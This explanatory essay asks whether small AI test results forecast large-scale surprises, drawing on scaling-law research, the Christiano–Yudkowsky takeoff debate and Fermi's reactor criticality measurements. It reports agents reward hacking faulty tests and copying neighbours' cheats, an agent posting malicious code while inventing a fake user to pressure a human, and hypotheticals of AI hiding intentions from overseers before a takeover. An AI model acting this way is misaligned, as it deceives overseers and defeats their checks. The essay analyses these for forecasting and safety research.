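# Do small-scale AI successes and failures predict surprises at larger scales?

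## What it means for a small result to predict a large one

People who develop a technology usually see it work or fail at a small scale before anyone builds a large version. Shipbuilders tow scale models through tanks, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) train small systems before they pay for big ones. Small versions matter most as guides when the large version brings a surprise. People have a chance to prepare if an earlier, weaker surprise pointed the same way; otherwise, the first clear sign is the event itself. Two AI researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, have long disagreed about whether very powerful AI will come with such warnings.

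A recent experiment with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, illustrates the difficulty of predicting a large result from a small one. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests for checking the code was faulty, and the instructions forbade writing code just to get past it. Writing such code is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a test without doing what its designers wanted. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated in this way. Vaid then linked agents running on the same model into networks of 256, showed each one the latest code of six neighbours, and planted one agent in each network that cheated in every round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Applying the 7% rate to every agent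 in the networks would have greatly underestimated cheating among agents with a cheating neighbour and overestimated it among the others.

Seeing another agent's cheat, rather than being in a large team, led agents to cheat. In teams of 4 and 16, 94% of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted cheated too. In teams of 256 whose shared record of past work was still empty, 2 of 159 agents cheated. A small test could therefore have predicted the cheating in the large system, provided its agents could also see a teammate's accepted cheat.

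### Models, training and tests

An AI model is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, by rules that nobody wrote by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes models as usually consisting of layers of simple connected units, loosely inspired by neurons, with a number (a "weight") for the strength of each connection. The weights make up nearly all of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. During training, software repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures the error and changes the parameters slightly to reduce it.

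Developers train leading models in two stages. Pre-training exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples, and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the model for particular uses, for instance by rewarding good answers. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, including computing power (known as "compute"), data and specialised labour.

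During pretraining, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. The pretraining loss is the model's average error, usually measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. A probability of 1/2 for the right piece gives a loss of one bit and a probability of 1/8 gives three bits, so a lower loss is better. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates the loss, or some other score, to model size, the amount of data or the amount of compute.

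Most users care about how well a model does downstream tasks, which are particular jobs such as arithmetic or translation, rather than about its loss. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a rule for scoring them. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), the average loss can follow a smooth curve as models grow while single tasks improve, level off or get worse. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compare this to the weather, where one day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. Any single task is a tiny part of what a model does, so performance on it can change quickly even when overall performance does not.

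### Senses of scale

Scale is the size of whatever people are increasing. For a model, that may be the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the amount of compute used. It may also be the number of agents working together, the length of a task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person), the number of times people use the system, or the stakes (how much harm or good depends on the outcome). For an aircraft or a reactor, it is its physical size.

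A result can be small by one of these measures and large by another. Training compute grows roughly with parameters multiplied by data, so if a developer increases both at the same rate, a model 256 times larger takes about 256 × 256 times as much compute to train. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) calculates on this basis that one training run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million. The paper's comparison of two model designs was small in parameters, with no model above 134 million, but its roughly 1,500 runs together used as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs.

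Vaid's study is uneven in a different way. It used 20,111 agents, but they did only short programming exercises, and little was at stake if they cheated.

The number of times a model is used is a separate kind of scale, because it can grow by a factor of a million while the model stays the same. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that safety tests typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If each query has a probability p of producing some harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer in n queries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one in 100,000, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of catching the fault, while a million queries from the public are all but certain to produce it. One bad answer in a million queries hardly matters if the harm is slight, but Jones and colleagues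 note that for high-stakes risks a single failure could be catastrophic, and a clean result on the small test gives almost no assurance against that.

A precursor is an earlier, smaller or weaker system that shares much of the later system's design. This shared design is the reason to expect results to carry over. For example, a language model with 4 million parameters is a precursor of one with a billion. Pocket calculators could add long before language models could, but they are not precursors of language models because their design is too different.

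### Surprise, and how to measure a jump

A surprise is a result far from what a stated forecast or extrapolated trend implied beforehand. "Beforehand" is the most important part of this definition, because once an event has happened, a motivated person can nearly always find one measure on which it looks smooth and another on which it looks sudden.

Surprise also differs from discontinuity, which is a jump on a measured trend. A bridge may break the length record by a wide margin and surprise nobody, because the plans had been public for years. An expert who hasn't followed the progress of chess programs may be astonished by one that is exactly on trend.

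*Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, by the research group AI Impacts, expresses the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a score has been rising by 2 points a year and stands at 50, and the next system scores 150, the jump of 100 points is worth 50 years of progress. AI Impacts then subtracts the time that passed since the last data point, so if the new system came one year later, the discontinuity is 49 years. In general, a move from a to b after t years, on a trend of r points a year, is a discontinuity of (b − a)/r − t years. Because of the subtraction, if a score stays flat for a century and then makes up all the lost ground in a day, there is no discontinuity by this measure, as the score is back where the trend would have put it.

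The size of the discontinuity depends heavily on the choice of the earlier trend. If the same score had been growing by 4% a year, it would also have gained 2 points in the following year, but compounding would have taken it from 50 to 150 in about 28 years, and the discontinuity would be 27 years instead of 49. If the score had been growing by a tenth of a point a year, the same jump would be a discontinuity of about a thousand years. The figure therefore depends on how slow earlier progress was as well as on how remarkable the new system is, and it does not measure importance.

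AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) examines 38 historical trends and counts a jump as large if it equals at least 100 years of progress at the previous rate. The researchers decide largely by judgement whether to fit a straight line or an exponential curve to the earlier data. They call a jump "robust" only if it clearly departs from a well-established trend, and not if those data are too sparse or noisy to support a firm expectation. The method can't be applied when a system does something for the first time, because it needs at least two earlier points to establish a rate.

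### How small and large results can pair up

A small system can succeed or fail, and so can the large one that follows it, which gives four combinations. "Failure" covers both inability and misbehaviour.

Developers hope that a design that succeeds in small models will also succeed in large ones. Lourie and colleagues tested this by asking whether a transformer, the standard kind of language model, works better with its normalization layers (steps that keep the numbers inside the network in a steady range) before or after the main processing steps. The field had taken nearly three years to settle that question. Putting the layers before the main steps worked better in their small models, and this is also today's practice in large ones. The researchers knew the accepted answer when they ran the test, so this is weaker evidence than a forecast would have been.

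The gain from a small-scale success can also shrink as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma, 2025) compared ten optimizers, the procedures that decide how training adjusts a model's parameters. The fastest trained models of 100 million parameters 1.4 times as fast as the standard choice, but models of 1.2 billion parameters only 1.1 times as fast. A developer who had planned a 1.2-billion-parameter run around the larger speedup would have been well short of the compute needed.

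When people talk about sudden abilities, they usually mean that smaller models failed at a task and larger ones succeeded. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of three-digit addition in GPT-3, OpenAI's family of language models. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. Someone who had tested only the smaller models could reasonably have concluded that language models can't add.

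A fault in a small test may also recur in a large deployment, and can do so predictably. Jones and colleagues tried to predict how likely the most dangerous query in a large set was to elicit harmful information. They estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each query in a small set, even when the model would almost always refuse, and extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities. An ordinary test records only whether an answer was harmful, so it would have missed most of these small failures. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

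Some large results have no small counterpart. A lone agent has no neighbours, so no test of a lone agent can show cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour. In other cases a small test was possible, but nobody thought to run it. Ganguli and colleagues stress that language models accept inputs on any subject, and that whole areas of competence may stay unknown until somebody happens to ask about them. These two situations look alike in the historical record, but better small-scale testing would help only with overlooked abilities, because it cannot reveal an effect that does not exist below a certain size.

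How often each combination occurs matters as much as whether examples of it exist. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, performance rose and fell, jumped abruptly, got worse as models improved, or showed too much noise or too little trend to extrapolate.

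Historians seldom have a count like that. People remember the large events, and a historian who starts from a famous one and searches backward will usually find something that looks like a precursor. This search misses the small successes that weren't followed by large ones, and without them nobody can tell a warning from a coincidence. A small success is evidence that a large one is coming only to the extent that such successes are more common before large events than when no large event follows.

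### Whether, when and how large

A small result can help predict whether a large event will happen, when it will happen, and how large it will be. It may predict one of these well and the others badly. In the addition example, scores under 1% did not help predict any of them. The 8% score at 13 billion parameters was a fair sign that the ability would develop, but it did not show how large a model would have to be to get most answers right, or how high the score would eventually go.

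A scaling law may give the loss to expect from a certain amount of compute, but it doesn't give a date. Predicting the year requires a second forecast, about when somebody will be willing and able to pay for that compute. A researcher may therefore be right about the size at which something happens and wrong by a decade about the date, or the other way round.

The size of a measured result is easy to confuse with the size of its consequences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which benchmark performance before release often seems to overstate how useful a system is in practice, because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real work. Someone who forecasts a benchmark score exactly may still be far off about how the system will affect an industry or the people who rely on it.

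## The argument over whether large jumps in AI will be preceded by smaller ones

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky both think that AI may become far more capable than people and that this could go very badly, but they disagree about the years before that happens. Christiano holds the gradualist view that somewhat weaker AI, with large effects of its own, will come before very powerful AI. Yudkowsky holds the jump view that AI may pass a threshold after which its effects could far exceed those of its precursors. A threshold here is a value of some quantity at which a system's behaviour changes in kind. If Christiano is right, studying the weaker systems can teach us a good deal about what the stronger ones will do and roughly when, whereas on Yudkowsky's view it may teach us little beyond the fact that something is coming.

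Christiano set out the gradualist case in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff Speeds". A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's summary of the dispute on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Christiano's essay revisited older arguments by the economist Robin Hanson and added new ones. Yudkowsky replied to the essay passage by passage in September 2021, and he and Christiano then argued for several weeks in an online chat that other researchers joined.

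### A slightly worse AI comes first

Christiano argues that a crude version of a thing is easier to build than a good one, so before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse. He adds that the slightly worse AI would make economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. If he is right about both, the world will already have changed enormously by the time the most powerful systems arrive.

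Hardly anyone disputes that a worse AI will come first. The argument depends on the claim that this worse AI will already have large effects, which Christiano supports on economic grounds. Suppose a developer could raise enough money to train an AI able to take over the world. Six months earlier, he argues, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much, train an AI that could merely transform the world, and earn extraordinary profits for six months. Similarly, he argues that before there is an AI that is great at improving itself, there will be one that is mediocre at it and improves more slowly.

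Christiano also drew a testable forecast from this view. He predicted that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year it takes about 23 years. He called this a slow takeoff. The name is easy to misread, because he expected much larger effects than Yudkowsky did from AI that came before superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything).

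A simple trick could still let one developer skip all the intermediate stages. Christiano thinks this is unlikely in a valuable field. Making something valuable generally takes a great deal of work, and the larger the reward, the more people are already doing that work, so they will have found most of the large gains that take little effort. On his account, the Wright brothers could get ahead of everyone because the first aeroplanes were worth so little that few people were working on them. AI was already attracting tens of billions of dollars in 2021, and he expected its progress to become less jumpy as the field grew.

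Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who took part in the 2021 conversations, summarised his position. On this view, things do happen for a first time, but on a small scale and in poor prototypes, such as the Wright brothers' Flyer or GPT-1, the first GPT model. Technologies make a big impact only after a lot of investment and research, as aircraft did in the decades after the first flight. A zero-to-one transition, the first time anyone can do something at all, would usually be a minor event.

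The gradualist view is compatible with new ideas. Christiano thinks a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one and takes work to catch up. In a large field, people notice it and invest in it well before it overtakes the old one, so anyone who plots both on a graph has data from before the lines cross. His examples are solar power, digital computers and early automobiles.

A critic on the forum LessWrong objected that this argument depends on how broadly one defines a field. Aeroplanes were a nearly empty field when the Wright brothers began, but flight in general, including balloons and airships, was fairly crowded. So after any jump, a gradualist could say that the winning technique had been a small field of its own. Christiano replied that he would be surprised if an uncrowded technology rapidly overtook the best existing way of doing something people care about a lot, even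 something as broad as making money. This version of the claim mostly avoids the objection, because people can identify the task before they know which technique will win.

Christiano saw about a 30% chance that output would double within a year without first doubling over a four-year period, and perhaps a 10–20% chance of the more extreme course of events that Yudkowsky expected.

### Precursors and hindsight

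Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse AI will come first, but he denies that this is very informative. Whatever happens, he says, people will be able to look back and find earlier systems that foreshadowed it. An hour before the first nuclear pile sustained a chain reaction, there was a pile that fell just short of doing so. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but none that flew at a fifth of its speed.

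Recording forecasts in advance guards against hindsight, and Christiano did this better than Yudkowsky. He named a result that would prove him wrong, and he repeatedly asked Yudkowsky to predict something that would happen before the end of the world. Yudkowsky mainly expected output to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI abruptly killed everyone, and nobody would be alive to check that forecast afterward. The two eventually agreed on a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad.

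Yudkowsky mainly disputes the claim about effects. He argues that a precursor with 95% of a later system's technology need not have even 10% of its effect. He asked where to find the company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon did and is now worth a tenth as much, or the cryptocurrency that preceded Bitcoin by a year, used nearly all the same ideas and carried a tenth as many transactions. Technology has to produce ability, and ability has to produce effects in the world. A small change in the technology can make a large difference at either stage.

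One of his examples is AlphaFold, a program from the AI company DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. He says AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of determining those shapes, while the original was not. Neither had changed much outside the laboratory by 2021. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and bureaucracy took up the rest of the time. The example also partly supports Christiano, because a smaller surprise came before the larger one. Yudkowsky says that the first AlphaFold shocked specialists, and that AlphaFold 2 shocked them again by doing far better than they expected. The first surprise was a fair sign that more progress would follow, but it did not lead specialists to expect so much.

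Yudkowsky expects laws and habits to limit the economic effects of weaker AI in the same way. Flawless machine translation would not abolish barriers to trade or migration, and where building houses is illegal, it will be illegal for AI to build them too. An AI strong enough to ignore the rules would not face these limits. If he is right, economic statistics would give little early warning, because they would show only modest effects from AI until it could ignore the rules.

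The AI's incentives may also change abruptly. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that can hide 95% of what its actions mean from the people running it. It does not attack, because it does not want to get caught. A slightly better AI that is very sure it can hide everything has a reason to attack, so a small gain in the ability to hide produces a large change in behaviour. He adds that if the weaker AI shows signs of avoiding detection, its operators will probably mistake them for good conduct, since they will see only an AI that avoids doing things they dislike.

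Self-improvement could also have a threshold. If each improvement leads to slightly less than one further improvement of the same size, the process dies out, and if it leads to slightly more than one, the process keeps growing, like the reaction in a nuclear pile. Christiano does not accept that this makes the change sudden. People can measure how well AI advances AI without human help, and he expects this performance to rise continuously, like performance on other jobs. He asked why AI should go from advancing the field far more slowly than human researchers to advancing it explosively in less than a year. Yudkowsky answered by pointing to the one case where he thinks something like that has already happened.

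### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's example of a large jump is human evolution. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of humans' brain machinery but far less than 10% of humans' effect on their surroundings.

Christiano called this the best argument for the jump view, though still a weak one. Evolution selected for whatever helped individual animals survive and breed, not for usefulness, and the ability of large groups of humans to do science and engineering was close to a side effect. Features that nobody is trying to improve often change quickly in human technology too. AI developers, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful, so he expected usefulness to grow much more steadily. He thought an AI at the chimpanzee's stage of development would look nothing like a chimpanzee, and that in the world of 2018 it would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive advantage over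 everyone else.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, another AI researcher, Richard Ngo, splits this answer into two claims. The first is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had been selecting for the ability to build up culture all along. The second is that AI developers, unlike evolution, will keep working on whatever makes their systems more capable. Developers do try to make AI more capable, but nobody can rerun evolution to check the first claim.

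Yudkowsky replied that evolution's aims are irrelevant. Natural selection adds only a limited number of genes at a time. If a modest number of them turned an animal that could manage a chimpanzee's life into one that could build spaceships, then some small changes to a mind's design can add many abilities at once. Christiano had given a reason why AI might develop more smoothly, but he had not shown that it would.

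Christiano also disputes that the rise of humans was as abrupt as it looks. His best guess is that early humans were just clever enough to take off over a few hundred thousand years, which is also about how long evolution needs to improve a brain meaningfully. A cleverer successor would have overtaken them if they had been slower, and a less clever ancestor would have taken off first if they had been faster. On this reading, humans could take over without a leap in brain design once their brains were good enough for culture to build up faster than biology could change.

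### How much other technologies count

The human case is a single example, so it shows at most that such a jump is possible, not how likely one is. Other participants in the 2021 conversations therefore argued about what the history of technology can add.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, starts from a base rate. If one past technology in 20 had made the kind of jump in question, he would start by giving AI a 5% chance of doing the same, then adjust for what he knew about AI in particular. He compares this to judging a randomly generated claim that a stranger has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. Few people do, so the claim is probably false, but it becomes much more likely if you learn that she runs a haunted house every Halloween. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19, so a fact that is twice as likely if a jump is coming as if it is not would raise the chance only to about 10%. A fact 19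 times as likely would raise it to 50%.

Rob Bensinger, who largely took Yudkowsky's side, thinks such a starting point counts for little once people know what kind of thing they are dealing with. He imagines an alien in 1800 revealing that new physics will one day make possible a bomb that can destroy a city. Anyone estimating how much more damage the bomb could do would learn almost nothing from the history of boats and buildings, and much more from even rough reasoning about physics. He compares this to shoppers in a bookshop, who don't worry that most shops sell no books. His own starting point for AI is human intelligence, which let people master chemistry and particle physics even though neither played any part in their evolution.

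Shah agreed that entirely new physics would be a good reason to move a long way from 5%, but could not see an equivalent for AI. He thought human-level AI might just be a larger version of existing AI, in which case reaching human level would be no more special than building the first bridge longer than ten metres. When another participant made a rough list of technologies, far more than 5% of which had seen big jumps, Shah pointed out that a jump somewhere in a technology's history is much more likely than a jump at one particular point, such as the arrival of human-level AI.

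Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had a more practical objection. If he gave a sudden jump in AI more than a 5% chance because he couldn't rule it out on physical grounds, he did not see how to avoid giving the same chance to countless start-ups with plausible stories about revolutionising their industries. He mentioned the investor Peter Thiel, who had done extremely well financially and had backed many companies with grand plans for physical technology, but Karnofsky didn't think any of them had come close to achieving those plans.

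Bensinger had already suggested that AI differs from an ordinary start-up because general intelligence, unlike coffee, has taken over the world once before. This supports the jump view less than it seems to, because Karnofsky said he had good reasons to think that AI, unlike most other inventions, might take over the world. He doubted whether it would do so suddenly, and the human example settles that question only for someone who already accepts Yudkowsky's reading of that example.

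### Before and After

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded. They divide the development of AI into Before, when AI can neither kill everyone nor stop people from changing its goals, and After, when a superintelligence could succeed if it tried. Their central argument is that developers can safely test an AI's goals only Before, but need the results to hold After.

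Online material for the book, reproduced by a commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, compares this to choosing a dictator. Making your co-worker Bob the mock dictator of your town would be a poor test of whether he would abuse real power, because the townspeople could still beat him up and take the job away, and nobody can do that to a man who commands the army.

This discussion took place under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI alignment (making AI do what people intend). Barak calls the book's outlook "binary". He argues that AI's abilities have grown continuously, though exponentially, and that different skills pass the human level at different times, so he sees no single moment that divides Before from After. He expects many accidents and harmful outcomes long before any AI could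 kill everyone, and therefore more than one chance to learn.

Yudkowsky replied that the gap is between failures people can learn from and failures that kill the observer. Even if AI moves smoothly from one to the other, he argued, lessons learned from the first kind must still hold for the second. He is right logically, since an AI's ability can increase steadily and still pass a point where mistakes become fatal. But the existence of that point doesn't show that the lessons will fail to carry over. Another commenter noted that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The argument that the lessons won't carry over depends on Bob's situation, in which the person or system being tested has reasons to behave well that will later disappear.

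Barak answered that Bob would in practice hold a long series of real jobs, from intern to manager to mayor. He thought it very unlikely that a badly motivated AI could surprise everyone at the end, because it would have to hide its intentions perfectly at every stage while being unable to do anything else perfectly. If things did end in disaster, he thought, it would be because people had "many shots and missed them all".

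Another comment on Barak's review describes how the evidence could still run out. Suppose that AIs above some level of ability, X, can reliably hide their intentions, and that taking over becomes possible only at a much higher level, Y. Researchers could then study only the schemers below X, but their methods would have to work all the way up to Y. The schemers they caught might also be unrepresentative, since those that get caught differ in important ways from those that don't. Yudkowsky made a similar point about concealment in 2021, but this comment is clearer about the conditions under which the problem would arise. Small failures give good warning if AIs become dangerous before they can reliably hide their intentions, but much poorer warning otherwise.

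Critics have also asked whether the book assumes a fast takeoff without defending it. Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), argues that the book's claim that humanity gets only one real attempt makes sense only if AI improves abruptly, and she found just two sentences about fast takeoff in its introduction. She also recalls that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent a good while there. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff, and his exchange with Barak supports this for the basic problem of testing. Her objection is stronger against the book's confidence. If AI improves gradually to a point where failure would be fatal, such a failure is possible, but Yudkowsky and Soares need further reasons to call it nearly certain. A review in Lawfare likewise lists what will happen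 before the first superhuman AI among three open questions that they do not settle.

Soares gave one such reason on the podcast Clearer Thinking. An AI that mostly does what people want during training may still be doing something slightly different, and a slight difference in a small, simple system can become very large once the system is smarter. On this account, the small fault exists and people might see it, but they could learn little from its size about how large the later problem will be.

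### Gradualism without optimism

People who expect gradual progress in AI can still worry that it will end badly. Christiano said in 2021 that his worry about AI was almost unrelated to the speed of takeoff. He argued that new competitors with their own goals could take control of the future from people whether they arrived over a decade or over a weekend, though he agreed that a fast takeoff makes advance preparation more useful.

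The book's critics have also had to clarify their views. In a discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to her review, Collier wrote that she had not meant that gradual progress would definitely keep people safe, and that she would agree with a book that claimed the chance of everyone dying was unacceptably high. The philosopher William MacAskill, answering *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, denied believing that everything will be fine as long as AI's abilities stay on trend.

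Christiano opened a series of public lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he meant that AI systems would pursue goals and be in charge, and that an ordinary person or even a president would be as powerless to stop them as one individual trying to stop the US military. In an interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk of takeover within the next year at nearer 10% than 1%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if development does not slow. He put the risk of takeover within three years near 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026).

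These estimates fit poorly with his 2018 forecast. World output has lately grown by only a few per cent a year. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and output then doubled within a single year, no four-year doubling would have come first, and the takeoff would have been fast by his own definition. He had always allowed a substantial chance of that, so the new figures do not contradict the old ones, but they mean the leading gradualist now takes seriously a future with very little economic warning.

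Even without smaller jumps, warning could come from small failures in tests. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) recounts that Christiano, speaking in Toronto, described a safety test earlier in the year in which an AI agent posted malicious code and invented a fake user to press a human into accepting it. He treated this small, contained failure as evidence about a much larger one, which makes sense only if the AI in the test is similar enough to the AI he fears.

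### Whether the first aeroplane has already flown

Soares had put that condition at the centre of the dispute in October 2021. He described Christiano as believing that AI researchers already have basically all the fundamental insights they need and must now do the painstaking work of scaling. On this view, AI's equivalent of the Wright Flyer was AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program that helped to start the current wave of AI. The field is now in the equivalent of the long slog from first flight to commercial aviation. Yudkowsky thinks large insights are still missing. In his view, the AI that matters may simply start to reason generally one day, just as the Wright Flyer needed no historical precedent to fly.

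If current models are early versions of the AI that matters, tests on them can help predict whether a given ability or fault will appear in a stronger system, even if the date and the size of the effect stay uncertain. If that AI will instead be a fundamentally different technology, studying current models may be like studying balloons to learn about aeroplanes.

Barak accepts that superintelligence might require a completely different approach. If it does, he thinks people should expect it later and worry less about the current kind of AI. Christiano's forecast of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, by contrast, is about the path AI developers are already on.

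## Nuclear reactors and bombs

Yudkowsky uses the nuclear pile as a model for an AI that begins to improve itself. A pile has a threshold that physicists can define exactly. It was an early kind of reactor, often just a stack of graphite bricks with lumps of uranium among them. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and two or three new neutrons. Some of these escape from the pile and nuclei absorb some without splitting, but others split more nuclei and continue the chain reaction.

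Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that splits easily, and the rest tends to capture fast neutrons. The graphite slows the neutrons. Slow neutrons are so much more likely to split uranium-235 that they make up for its scarcity. Reed (2020) explains this in *Piles of piles*, a survey of about 90 piles that six countries built between 1939 and 1946.

### The multiplication factor

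The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. If k is below 1, a neutron that enters the pile from an outside source leads on average to k neutrons in the next generation, k² in the one after that, and so on. The total is 1 + k + k² + …, or 1/(1 − k). The pile therefore amplifies the source 10 times at k = 0.9, 100 times at 0.99 and 1,000 times at 0.999, but the reaction dies out once the source is gone. At k = 1, each generation is as large as the last and the reaction continues without a source. Above 1, it grows. Physicists call a pile critical once k reaches 1.

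The neutron count climbs slowly and then shoots upward, and it is hard to predict from the count alone where the steep part will come. The inverse of the amplification is much easier to extrapolate. It equals 1 − k, so it is 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 in the three cases above, and it falls in a straight line to zero as k rises to 1. An experimenter can add material in steps, plot the inverse after each step, and extend the line to estimate how much material will make the pile critical. Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues (2021), in *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems*, credit the physicist Enrico Fermi with this method, which laboratories still use.

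The method works much better close to the threshold than far from it. Hutchinson and colleagues later estimated the critical mass of pure uranium-235 from measurements that the Los Alamos laboratory made in 1944 and 1945 on balls of uranium metal too small to be critical. The smallest ball weighed 525 grams, about 1% of the critical mass, and the largest weighed about 15 kilograms. Estimates from the small balls varied widely, while those that included the largest ball agreed better with each other and with the modern value.

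### Chicago Pile-1

Fermi's team built the first critical pile, Chicago Pile-1, under the stands of a sports field at the University of Chicago in the autumn of 1942. In his account, *Fermi on Chicago Pile-1*, he recalled that physicists had first tested thirty piles too small for a chain reaction.

These small piles were useful for finding out whether a larger pile of the same material could become critical. Neutrons leak out through the surface of any real pile, so its effective k, which determines whether it is critical, is lower than its infinite k, the value for an infinitely large pile of the same material. Leakage matters less as a pile grows, so a large enough pile will become critical if the infinite k is above 1. If the infinite k is below 1, no amount of that material will be enough.

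Fermi invented the exponential experiment to measure the infinite k in a small pile, according to *Enrico Fermi and the Physics and Engineering of a nuclear pile* (2008). His team put a neutron source near the bottom of a column of graphite and uranium and measured how quickly the neutrons thinned out toward the top. If the material produced exactly as many neutrons as it absorbed (an infinite k of 1), leakage through the sides would make their number fall exponentially, at a rate that depends on the column's width. A slower fall meant k was above 1. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952), a report from the time of the experiment that stayed secret until 1951, gives the figures for a column about 2.5 metres wide. Leakage alone would have cut the neutrons by a factor of 2.7 every 58 centimetres. The measured distance was 63 centimetres, and from this difference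 the team calculated an infinite k of 1.032.

Earlier columns had failed the test. Reed records k values of about 0.87 and 0.918, which meant that no pile of those materials could have worked, however large. These results applied only to those materials and arrangements. In August 1942 the team received very pure uranium oxide and measured a k of 1.04, its first value above 1.

In Germany, a misleading small-scale failure set back the reactor programme. Reed recounts that Walther Bothe concluded in January 1941 that graphite absorbed too many neutrons to be useful. His measurement was wrong, but it led the programme to turn to heavy water, which was hard to obtain. The programme still had no self-sustaining reaction when the war ended.

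Fermi's team had three combinations of materials for the full-sized pile and tested each in its own small pile. Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official 1945 account, gives an infinite k of 1.07 for uranium metal and 1.04 and 1.03 for uranium oxide in two grades of graphite. The builders put the best materials near the centre and worked upward in layers. Each night they left indium foil near the middle of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it.

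Because the pile was changing size, they adjusted the inverse plot slightly. If the infinite k had been exactly 1, the foil's activity would have grown with the square of the pile's radius, so the squared radius divided by the activity would have stayed the same from layer to layer. With k above 1, this quotient would fall, and it would reach zero when the pile became critical. Fermi's report includes these measurements:

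| Layers built | Foil activity (counts per minute) | Squared radius ÷ activity |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 25 | 148 | 270 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

The activity nearly tripled over the last three layers in the table, but the quotient fell steadily. A straight line through the quotients for layers 15 and 36 reaches zero at about layer 49. A line through layers 45 and 51 reaches zero at about layer 54, and one through layers 51 and 54 does so at about layer 56, which is about where the pile became critical. Even the earliest forecast is only seven layers too early, and this is a safe error because it would have made the builders careful too soon.

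The builders added one more layer and stopped. With all the neutron-absorbing cadmium strips removed, the effective k was about 1.0006. By the most cautious estimates, the pile would have needed to be a third taller, and the builders had wrapped the site in balloon cloth in case they needed to pump out the air, which also absorbs neutrons. Fermi later calculated that estimates of k from the small piles had been too low by only 0.003 or 0.004.

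The next reactor, the X-10 pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, also became critical earlier than forecast, because it needed less uranium than expected. Snell and Weinberg describe its first night, in November 1943, in *History and accomplishments of the Oak Ridge Graphite Reactor*. The directors had gone home, leaving orders that the reactor should not become critical before morning. At four o'clock, a physicist named Louis Slotin had to drive into town and wake them.

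### How fast the reaction grew

The plot showed Fermi's team where the threshold was, but not how fast the reaction would grow beyond it. That depends on delayed neutrons, which physicists had discovered in 1939. Most neutrons from a splitting nucleus come out at once, but about 0.65% come out seconds or even a minute later, when fragments of the nucleus decay. Chicago Pile-1 exceeded the threshold by only 0.06%, so without the delayed neutrons each generation would have been slightly smaller than the last. The reaction could therefore grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons arrived.

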